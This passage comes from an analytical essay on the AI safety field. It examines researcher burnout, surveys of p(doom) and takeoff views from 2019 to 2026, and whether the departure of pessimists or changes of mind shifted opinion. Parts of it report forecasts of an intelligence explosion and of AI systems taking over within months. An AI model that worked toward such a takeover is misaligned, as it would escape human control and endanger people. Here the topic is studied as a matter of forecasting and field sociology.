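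There is now far more evidence on academics. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026) conducted a meta-analysis covering 138,446 early-career researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, titled *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*. They estimated that about 30% had elevated symptoms of depression and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety. Depression was two to three times as common among them as in the general population of the same age, and anxiety three to five times as common. Academia is therefore a poor standard of normality, since a field with the same rates would still have much more depression and anxiety than the general population.

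Dreisoerner and colleagues also found that the choice of questionnaire accounted for about a third of the variation in how common problems appeared to be. Symptom severity averaged 36 on a 100-point scale in studies that surveyed whoever was easy to reach, as Greenberg's did, and about half that in studies with random or complete samples. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways.

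Of the three components of burnout, the early-career researchers scored worst on feeling ineffective, ahead of exhaustion and detachment. Doctoral students in psychology or engineering evidently can feel that they are achieving nothing without expecting a catastrophe. An alignment researcher who says the same may have reached a conclusion about alignment, or may just be describing a feeling common among early-career researchers.

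### The job or the subject

Another commenter accepted that the rates were similar but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that academia is notorious for poor pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety produces just as much anxiety and loneliness without those pressures, they reasoned, something else must be causing them, and the obvious candidate is thinking about catastrophe every day.

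This argument depends on the rates being similar, for which the evidence is weak, and on AI safety jobs being secure. Kelly Bene disputed the second assumption in a reply. Nobody has published a census of permanent jobs in the field, but a 2025 estimate put the staff of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. Research fellowships in the field were expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. Many fellowships are part-time or last only a few months, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but temporary work is clearly a large part of the field.

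People who finish one fellowship often apply for another, or for a grant or an extension. Kelly Bene cited a dataset of 647 former fellows, of whom 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, tracked 18 people after their extensions ended. Five months later, a third were doing independent research and three were unemployed. Postdocs tend to have contracts that last years. Bene thought that, in this respect, comparing AI safety with academia might even understate how insecure AI safety work is.

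Kelly Bene showed that insecurity is widespread, but not that it causes the strain. Insecurity affects recent entrants most, and Greenberg's respondents may have had steadier jobs. Individual cases give mixed evidence. Möhn's attempt to become an alignment researcher failed for lack of another grant, as an academic career might. But the writer at Coefficient Giving had nine years of stable, well-funded employment and was miserable for much of it. Kelly Bene argued only that similar rates can't prove that existential risk adds strain of its own, not that it adds none.

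People who work closely with those under strain tend to think the field's subject contributes to it. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, describes patterns in clients from the field that go well beyond fear of doom, and attributes them to working on what many people there believe may be the most important problem in the world. A senior programme manager similarly told someone spending the summer of 2026 at an AI safety office in the Bay Area that burnout could be high even among people who didn't work the longest hours, because they found it hard to justify stopping.

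The person who reported this conversation had seen one fellow resident arrive well connected and ready to change careers, then burn out quickly and return to a more conventional path. Workload didn't seem to be the cause. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area their colleagues talked about AI over lunch and housemates talked about it at home. But other residents complained of unclear instructions and senior people who didn't follow through, which could happen anywhere.

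Difficulty switching off fits both explanations. The Massachusetts postdocs with more control over the boundary between work and private life felt their lives were better balanced, and those who felt this way were less likely to have symptoms of anxiety or depression. Lo and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so depressed people may judge their lives more harshly. Still, the association appears in a group with no special reason to fear extinction. AI safety may add a moral reason to ignore the boundary. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" when the need is effectively unlimited.

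Climate scientists would make a better comparison than postdocs, because they too study a danger that most people around them worry about less. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that workers in AI safety and governance may suffer similar distress about an anticipated future, and that this distress grows as evidence accumulates. Its author knew of no study of this in AI safety and reasoned by analogy. The analogy would help more if someone had measured both despair and departures among climate scientists.

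The most practical test would be to compare people within AI safety. If fellows on three-month contracts are much more strained than permanent staff who share their forecasts, the job is probably the cause. If both groups are equally strained, and more so than people in similar jobs elsewhere, the subject is the more likely cause. Even then, as another forum commenter pointed out, the conviction that the stakes are enormous produces both hard work and anxiety, so it may be difficult to reduce the anxiety without losing some of the hard work.

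### Earlier surveys

The earlier surveys were done closer to the years when fast-takeoff views may have declined, but they are even less informative about alignment researchers. A 2018 survey measured how common mental health problems were in the effective altruism community and what effects they had. A second survey, in 2021, deliberately left out those measurements. Its organisers wanted to know what help people needed, so they sought out people who were struggling.

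The organisers received 352 responses. Of the 322 people who said what they could use support with, 66% chose anxiety, 60% depression and 49% burnout. The organisers had advertised for people with problems and removed four respondents who had none, so these percentages don't measure how common the problems were among effective altruists. They also can't show that things had become worse since 2018.

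The organisers did not list existential dread as an option, and at most seven people wrote it in. Many more might have ticked it if it had been listed. But it did not stand out among the write-in answers, which also included brain fog, guilt and trouble focusing. The organisers did not ask how respondents were involved in effective altruism, so we cannot identify those who worked on AI.

One reader suggested avoiding the selection problem by using the 2020 reader survey of Scott Alexander's blog instead. It asked about mental illness, and 993 respondents considered themselves effective altruists. They answered because they read the blog, so they should be more typical than people who answer a survey about mental health. But considering oneself an effective altruist is very different from doing alignment research.

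AE Studio, a company that funds and carries out alignment work, ran the first of these surveys to focus on alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). The company recruited about 125 of them, almost all through LessWrong, by promising to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. The researchers generally did not think that current work was on track to solve alignment. They also scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often.

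This combination doesn't show that anxious people become pessimists and burn out, because neuroticism is a fairly stable trait and doesn't measure how someone is coping this year. The sample consisted of people who were still working on alignment, including some who led organisations. Mild doubt that the field will succeed is evidently normal among people who stay, so it would be a poor way to predict who will leave. About 60% of the sample had been involved for less than two years, so most could not have described the field before 2022.

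### The missing link between strain and belief

None of these surveys, and apparently no other published survey, has tested whether people with a high p(doom) are more strained than their colleagues or more likely to think of leaving. The same is true of views on takeoff. Researchers have collected data on these beliefs separately from data on strain and thoughts of leaving. Before a 2026 summit on existential security, for example, the organisers asked leading figures for their probability of catastrophe, their timelines and how they would allocate resources.

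Berg and colleagues came closest, by asking the same people about their personalities and their opinions of alignment research. They have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check whether the more neurotic respondents were more pessimistic. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't directly test the selection claim, which is about departures and takeoff.

Even with a question about p(doom), a survey as small as Greenberg's could reliably detect only a large difference between pessimists and other researchers. Suppose 100 people answered, half of them pessimists, and 45% of the whole group had considered leaving or cutting back. The gap would have to be nearly 30 points, such as 59% among pessimists and 31% among the rest, for the survey to have a good chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10-point gap would take almost 800 respondents, not far below the estimated staff of all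 self-described AI safety organisations in 2025.

Disagreement may matter more than how frightening a belief is. The therapists told Rodriguez that some people in these fields could no longer relate well to close friends who disagreed with them on an important question. Her examples were whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, and whether it is acceptable to work on safety at a company like OpenAI. If being outnumbered is a strain, believers in fast takeoff would have found the field harder to stay in as their view became less common, whatever their p(doom). The same strain would also have affected Jessica Taylor at MIRI in 2017, where she was the one who doubted that AGI was near. This is a guess, but a survey could test it by asking people how far their views differ from their colleagues'.

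Greenberg's question asked whether people had thought about leaving and, as he described it, had no time limit, so the 45% may include people who had one bad month several years ago and have been content since. Academic surveys show that such thoughts are only loosely tied to people's plans. *Majority of junior-level academics are thinking about quitting, survey finds* (Research Professional News) reported that 71% of postdocs on fixed-term contracts in Germany in 2023 were unhappy and would consider resigning. Yet *The effect of COVID-19 on the postdoctoral experience* (preLights) summarised a US survey from 2020, the year of *Nature*'s 51%, in which 70% of postdocs still intended to stay in academia.

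Thoughts of quitting sometimes lead to quitting. Dreisoerner and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 50% of doctoral candidates leave before finishing. AI safety may lose fewer people, since MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field. Neither figure shows how many of those who left were worn out, or what they believed at the time.

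## What surveys show about the views of those who stayed

AI safety researchers have answered survey questions about doom and takeoff periodically since at least 2019, so there is some record of their opinions from the years when the fast takeoff view is supposed to have become less popular. If pessimists had left in large numbers, their share of these samples should have fallen. But nobody running the surveys tracked who had left the field, and a pessimist may be missing from a sample because they were busy that month.

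### Opinion from 2019 to 2021

In 2019 staff at AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively hopeful that developers would make advanced AI safely: Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. All five seemed to expect no sudden jump in ability. AI Impacts had chosen them for their optimism, which usually goes with a belief in gradual takeoff, so we can infer little about the rest of the field from their agreement. Shah was optimistic but not complacent, giving a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra effort and so a 10% chance that it wouldn't.

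Their remarks about other people are more useful. Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky years earlier, said that over time more people seemed to have "distanced themselves" from the scenario of a very fast leap in one place, by which he meant that they had dropped the view, not that they had quit. He also complained that his opponents had stopped answering their critics once they had funding and recognition. Shah said that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff. He said he had no clear picture of its reasons but expected that hearing them would move him towards that view. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research the year before, which may have influenced Shah's opinion, but its researchers were still at work.

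The best evidence from this period is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios described how it happened. One scenario, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was the classic fast takeoff, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.

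The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. A quarter of respondents gave the *Superintelligence* scenario 20% or more, and at least one gave it 70% or more. People who took that scenario seriously were therefore still answering surveys in 2020, but few of them thought it was the most likely way for things to go wrong.

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field. All of the respondents had stayed, so departures cannot explain the change. No other survey from these years gives such direct evidence that researchers changed their minds.

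However, it doesn't quite show that people had stopped believing in fast takeoff. The three researchers point out that respondents may just have come to think some other disaster would happen first. Almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose someone in 2015 knew of only two ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and gave 80% to a hostile superintelligence and 20% to war. If they later heard of several more and gave those half of the total, the superintelligence's share would fall to 40%, even if they still expected takeoff to last a week.

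The 69% also depends on people's memories, and it includes anyone who went from 90% to 85%. Some loss of confidence would be normal anyway, because people often join a field soon after its main argument has persuaded them, when they are likely to be most confident in it.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to roughly 117 people working on long-term AI issues (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been for each of two reasons: humanity did too little technical safety research, or AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20% and 30%, respectively, and mean answers of about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

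In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his 2021 survey, 19 respondents named one of those organisations and did safety or strategy research, and 11 of them (58%) gave an answer above 10% to his first question. He thought the difference partly reflected a change in the field, but also that his original guess might have been wrong. Even a random sample of 19 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The comparison is also weak evidence of a change because the 2017 figure was a guess rather than a survey result.

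MIRI's staff do not seem to have been under-represented, since they made up about 15% of the people Bensinger contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. He also contacted people who had recently left OpenAI, which few other surveyors have done. But these people had left a company, not necessarily the field, and he didn't report their answers separately.

The 73 people who did not reply matter more. If their answers to the first question would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 18%. If they would have averaged 50%, it would be about 42%. Either is possible, because pessimists might have been keen to register alarm or too tired of the subject to reply. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested that people willing to publish an estimate under their own names may tend to have lower ones.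 Knowing that Bensinger was running the survey might also have influenced some answers.

### Missing from the sample but not from the field

The clearest case of missing pessimists is *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published in 2024 by FAR AI, a research organisation. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer spoke to safety experts chosen for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easy they were to track down. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Many participants criticised MIRI, and nobody was there to give its side.

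MIRI's pessimistic leaders were not among the interviewees, but they had not left the field. They had turned towards policy and communication, and were more active in public than they had been for years. Four interviewees thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning that AI able to automate AI research would produce superintelligence within months or less. One thought it unlikely. The other 12 gave no clear view or didn't discuss it, so the four-to-one split can't be taken to represent the whole group.

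The four researchers did not all mean the same thing by a fast takeoff. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world could go from near-normality to out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, and the upper end of that range is closer to what Christiano's side of the debate would call slow. Hubinger, who was interviewed after leaving MIRI, also stressed the moment when AI becomes able to do AI research.

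Recruiting through a forum can also leave people out. In the 2024 survey that Berg and colleagues ran on LessWrong, no respondent named MIRI as an employer, although some did not name an employer. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their colleagues did, so impressions of what "the field" believes can be unreliable. Researchers could also misjudge one another's views on takeoff, so Byrnes's sense of being vastly outnumbered may be exaggerated.

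A third reason a survey can miss people is that they were not invited to the event where it was held. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to this. Asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, they gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. Nine people, or 15%, put it at 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. At least one person at the summit was therefore above the level at which, on the simple version of the exit claim, researchers give up and leave.

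The median is close to Bensinger's figures of 20% and 30% from five years earlier. The respondents and questions differ, so the comparison can't rule out a loss of pessimists in between, but it gives no sign of one.

Some readers thought the summit had a narrow guest list. One commenter called it an echo chamber, arguing that the organisers had selected heavily for people from one cluster of opinion, which the commenter guessed represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had then recommended reading by some of the cluster's most prominent members, polled the guests, and presented the results as the views of leaders and key thinkers.

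The organiser accepted that the guests leaned that way, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the reading had influenced the answers less than the critic supposed. Soon after the event's platform opened, guests' own votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and many guests had presumably thought about the questions long before. A second commenter said that this missed the point, because MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people at Anthropic all care about existential risk too, yet disagree with the summit's main cluster and with one another. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each group, and guessed that they had done so only moderately well. One guest thought that two or three of the commenter's five groups were decently represented.

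Another reader argued that the bias ran the other way, because people who think AGI is distant or not very dangerous seldom become leaders in AI safety. Attendees at a summit of such leaders would therefore rate the risk higher than experts in general do. The two complaints could both be right, since the summit may have had too few sceptics and too few of the most extreme pessimists.

A few absences can change the results of a survey this small. If ten more people had answered and each had given an estimate of 90%, the mean would have risen from 34% to 42%, and the share at 70% or above from 15% to 28%. An invitation list could easily omit ten such people even if none of them had resigned.

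Who is counted as part of the field can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a survey in which AI experts gave such a catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The summit's guests answered a different question with a later deadline, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Surveys of AI experts usually include too few safety researchers to be much use here. In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 out of 1,090 people replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge.

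| Sample | Who answered | MIRI staff | Result on takeoff or timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts interviews, 2019 | 5 relative optimists | None | All seemed to expect no sudden jump |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 of 135 | Invited | 69% had lowered their estimate for the fast, single-AI scenario |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 | At least 5 | Not asked |
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023–24 | 17 experts | Approached, none available | 4 thought a hard takeoff likely, 1 unlikely |
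| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | None among the employers named | Most did not expect AGI within five years |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 guests | Not stated | Median date for AGI was 2033; takeoff speed not asked |

### Nobody asked the same people twice

None of these surveyors asked the same people the same question about takeoff at two different times, and apparently nobody else did so with AI safety researchers between 2015 and 2022. Gleave gave interviews for both AI Impacts and *Big Picture AI Safety*, but the interviewers asked different questions. The closest substitute is the 69% who remembered once being more worried about a sudden superintelligence. That figure can't show how much of the field's change came from changes in who was in it and how much came from people changing their minds.

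A study of a different question shows what the missing data would look like. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) rated the impact they expected AI to have on society by 2040. They used a scale that ranks technologies by importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. They had answered the same question nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025.

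The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But individual forecasts changed much more than these averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a full level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. The institute compared only people who answered both times, so all of the movement came from people changing their minds.

A panel like this could also test the selection claim directly, by checking what the people who later left had said at the start. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers expected a fast takeoff in 2015, and that 30 of the 100, including 20 of those 40, had left by 2022. The share expecting a fast takeoff would have fallen from 40% to 29% without anyone changing their mind. Any further fall among the 70 who stayed would be due to people changing their minds. Nobody collected the 2015 answers needed for this calculation.

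### Rapid progress comes back into favour

Since 2025, opinion has been moving towards the idea that AI will soon speed up its own development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. They define an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until it no longer needs human help. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, though 16 of the interviews included some doubt about explosive growth.

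The interviewees were AI researchers in general, not a sample of the safety field. Those at the leading companies took the idea more seriously than academics did. Some interviewees thought this was partly because "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Such a selection effect would concentrate believers at the companies rather than remove them from AI research. A PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics could therefore hide a belief in an intelligence explosion from their colleagues for years.

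Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. Their co-authors included Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic. They did not say that such an explosion was certain, and they may differ on how likely it is.

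Their main argument is about what happens once AI does all the research. Better software then works like a larger and faster research staff, which improves the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, called r, measure which effect is stronger. If r is below 1, progress gradually fades. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

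Other obstacles might well hinder an explosion. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce one. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however capable its designers are. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would matter.

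By September 2026 some observers thought belief in fast takeoff had become normal. The blogger who published Ramez Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) wrote in an introduction that the belief was widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and AI safety people. A year earlier, Byrnes had thought hardly any safety researchers agreed with him. Both were giving impressions, and they had different scenarios in mind. Byrnes expects the leap to come from a new kind of AI. In the scenario that has become popular, the systems that take off descend from those that already write most of their makers' code. In either scenario, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within months, but the second comes after years of visible progress, so it does not vindicate everything MIRI used to say.

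The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, are better evidence of conversion because the group has published its views repeatedly. Its forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, the group published its *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

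Less than three months later, they changed their minds sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of that year.

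Christiano's change of emphasis is more striking, given his role in the original debate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This is mainly a forecast about dates, and he may still think that weaker systems come first. But a takeover within a year would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output in his 2018 test, so dangerous systems would have arrived without the economic boom he had expected.

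These forecasters were already taking part in the debate, and new evidence changed their views within months. None had left the field and come back. Changes of mind on this scale could explain the earlier drift away from fast takeoff even if nobody left the field, but they may not be the actual explanation. The evidence of 2026 was unusually dramatic, whereas the earlier drift took years, and many new people joined the field during that time.

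So many people changed their views at once partly because they had made the same mistake of underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, as had Todd. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly.

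Some people think the latest shift has gone too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, while the main disagreement is over what happens afterwards. A system could be superhuman at AI research but still lack the data it needs to master other subjects, so he thinks the estimate shouldn't change the minds of people who expect that obstacle. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but became less comfortable with that position as he thought about it and saw new evidence.

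## Could exits have changed the balance of opinion?

Even without data on individual researchers, a calculation with invented numbers shows how much exits could have mattered. If 40 of 100 researchers expect a fast takeoff, and 15% of them leave each year compared with 8% of the others, about 13 of the 40 and 33 of the other 60 remain after seven years. The share who expect a fast takeoff falls from 40% to 28%.

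In that example the field loses more than half its members, whereas the real field was growing quickly. We can add growth by assuming that 300 recruits join over the seven years, that 15% of them are believers and, for now, that none of them leave. The believers' share then ends at about 17%. If believers had left at 8% a year like everyone else, it would have ended at about 19%. Even if nobody had left, it would have fallen to 21%, because the recruits outnumber the original researchers by three to one and few of them expect a fast takeoff.

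The believers' higher exit rate therefore accounts for about two points of a 23-point fall. It removes nine or ten people from the field, and the effect of losing them depends on how many others join.

| Recruits over seven years | Size of field at the end | Believers' share if they leave at 15% | Believers' share if everyone leaves at 8% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 27.7% | 40.0% | 12.3 |
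| 50 | 96 | 21.1% | 28.2% | 7.1 |
| 300 | 346 | 16.7% | 18.9% | 2.2 |
| 950 | 996 | 15.6% | 16.4% | 0.8 |

*All figures are illustrative. The size of the field assumes that believers leave at 15%.*

In a field that only replaces its losses, as in the second row, despair among believers could noticeably shift opinion. It could also have a larger effect in a growing field if recruits leave too. If the 300 recruits arrive evenly over the seven years and then quit at the same rates as the veterans, the share ends at 15% with unequal exit rates and 20% with equal ones. The difference grows to five points, though recruitment still accounts for most of the change in the share.

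The most important invented number is the share of recruits who are believers, set at 15%. If it had been 40%, as among the original researchers, the higher exit rate would have lowered the overall share of believers only from 40% to 38% in the simpler version with 300 recruits. The model can't explain why newcomers would think differently from their predecessors, and apparently no published survey has recorded their views on takeoff when they arrived.

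It also leaves out changes of mind. If believers left no faster than anyone else, but a third of the original believers who stayed came to expect a slow takeoff, the share would again end near 17%. In a 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of the researchers remembered becoming less worried about a sudden superintelligence, so a shift of that size is plausible.

### How fast the field grew

The model's field grows by about 19% a year in the third row. The main source for comparing this with the real field is Stephen McAleese, who has counted AI safety researchers twice. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety, and added independent researchers. His total was about 300 technical researchers and 100 others. His lowest and highest guesses for the technical organisations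 add up to 99 and 558. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) reworked his figures and put the technical total between 110 and 552, with a mean of 267.

McAleese also collected other people's estimates of the number of technical researchers: about 30 in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Their definitions probably differ from his, so the apparent jump to 300 in 2022 is partly due to more thorough counting. But several other estimates for 2022 were between 100 and 200, and even growth from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022 is 27% a year, faster than in the model.

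McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in 2025, which is the source of the often-cited total of 1,100. It estimates that technical staff had been growing by 21% a year, with a marked acceleration around 2020. The early estimates are unreliable. The analysis implies about 50 people in 2015, but a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. He had assigned each organisation its current number of staff from the year it started, so the analysis wrongly counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. Correcting this would make the estimated growth steeper.

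McAleese's list allows a similar calculation with real organisations, using research area in place of takeoff views. The list has ten people at MIRI working on agent foundations. If they were all there in 2015, they made up between a fifth and a third of the field, depending on whether one uses McAleese's total or the commenter's. By 2025 MIRI's team had gone, and the three remaining agent foundations groups had eight people between them, just over 1% of the technical staff. If MIRI's ten had all stayed, the share would have been only 3%. Losing the best-known team in the area therefore lowered its share by less than two percentage points, and the rest of the fall came from growth in other areas.

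If anything, this overstates the loss, because the list leaves out people such as Garrabrant and Demski, who carried on independently. Working in a research area is also different from holding a belief about takeoff. But the example shows how easily a group can become a tiny minority while most of its members keep working.

### How many people leave

No one has published an annual exit rate for AI safety. The best substitute comes from the training programme MATS, but its figures start with its first cohort in winter 2021–22 and so miss most of the period in question.

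In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. If all the alumni had started work in the field, on average two years earlier, about 11% would have left each year, which falls between the model's two invented rates. But some of the other 20% presumably never found a job in the field, and counting them as exits inflates this estimate.

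An earlier survey gives a similar figure. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, though well over a third of these were working independently. Only one respondent was working on AI capabilities. More than half of the alumni didn't respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field are usually less inclined to fill in its surveys, so 78% is probably too high.

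Later data have the same problem. MATS (2026) warned that respondents to a 2025 survey of 123 alumni were heavily skewed towards the engaged and successful. Its table implies that more than 90% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, while its summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80%.

MATS also did not report what its alumni believed about doom or takeoff. A few of the comments from 2024 do sound like they came from people about to leave the field. One person had been applying for safety jobs for years, had begun to doubt that they would contribute anything, and found short-term grants too stressful. Another said the programme had made them feel they had no place in the community. The same troubles ended Möhn's attempt, and neither person mentioned expecting a catastrophe.

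### What if the leavers were unusually influential?

A headcount gives the same weight to a writer whom every newcomer reads and someone in their first month on a fellowship. Posts on the Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and discuss their work, give some idea of how unequal their output is. McAleese found that the number of posts per person roughly followed Lotka's law, an old rule about scientific publishing. In his version, if C people have written one post, about C/X<sup>2.3</sup> people have written X posts.

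About 80 people had written one post in the previous six months, so the curve predicts that 16 wrote two and six wrote three. If it holds up to 20 posts, about seven of the 113 authors wrote five or more, averaging eight each, and produced 30% of the site's posts in that period. Output is only a rough guide to influence, but the curve suggests that a few people could plausibly have had ten times the influence of a typical researcher.

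The model's field lost nine or ten believers to the higher exit rate. Suppose each of them had ten times the influence of anyone else and so counted as ten people. If those who left had stayed, believers would have had a weight of 58 + 95 = 153 out of a total of 441, or 35%. Without them, the share is 17%, so their exits lower it by 18 points, compared with two when everyone has equal influence.

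This case is deliberately extreme because it gives extra influence only to the believers who leave. If each of the original 100 had as much influence as ten recruits, whatever they believed, the share would end at 23% with unequal exit rates and 31% with equal ones. This difference is still large. It is the same as with only 30 recruits, because making each recruit a tenth as influential is equivalent to recruiting a tenth as many.

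The exit claim could be true even in a fast-growing field, but only if the field lost several of its most influential believers and stopped hearing from them. No such people appear in the record. Yudkowsky and Soares stayed, and MIRI's secrecy after 2018 reduced what newcomers could read without anyone having to resign. John Wentworth, the most prolific author in McAleese's data by a wide margin, also stayed. He was an independent researcher who later became one of the main critics of the field's direction.

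### Who leaves first

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of how departures can silence criticism. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people unhappy with a firm, a school or a political party can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty keeps some of them complaining when they could easily leave. The members who care most about quality often leave first, because they are the least willing to tolerate a decline. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them, and officials may welcome the drop in complaints.

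This matches the direction of the exit claim, in which the most alarmed researchers leave and take their warnings with them, so those who remain have less reason to worry. It also describes the departures from OpenAI fairly well, because people such as Leike could take their standards to another employer. But those critics stayed in the field after leaving OpenAI.

A researcher who despairs of alignment itself can't escape the catastrophe by leaving the field, whereas a parent can escape a bad school by choosing another. Later work on Hirschman's theory suggests that people who can't escape a problem may have more reason to organise against it. For example, a dictator who multiplies the price of water by five risks a revolt, because nobody can stop drinking. MIRI's turn to public campaigning looks more like this kind of organising than like a quiet exit.

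The philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that exit and voice are separate decisions. People can complain as they leave, as Adler and Coxon did, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman's mechanism predicts less criticism within the field only when people leave silently, and those people are the hardest to find.

Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling usually describes the opposite case, in which doubters leave and believers stay. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he offered it as an alternative to the standard explanation of why some cults grow more fanatical after a failed prophecy. The standard explanation is that people who have given away their possessions can't bear to admit a mistake, so each of them becomes more committed. Yudkowsky suggested that individual members might not change at all, and that the group's average commitment rises because the doubters leave. A shift of opinion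 in AI safety could likewise come from conversion, where people change their minds, or from selection, where people with certain views leave.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the movement around the novelist Ayn Rand, which split after her affair with her follower Nathaniel Branden became known. Many people followed Branden into a looser version of her philosophy, and the group that stayed with Rand was reportedly more fanatical afterwards. Yudkowsky also warned that the process can reinforce itself, because once a group has got rid of its outliers, its average moves and someone else becomes the oddball.

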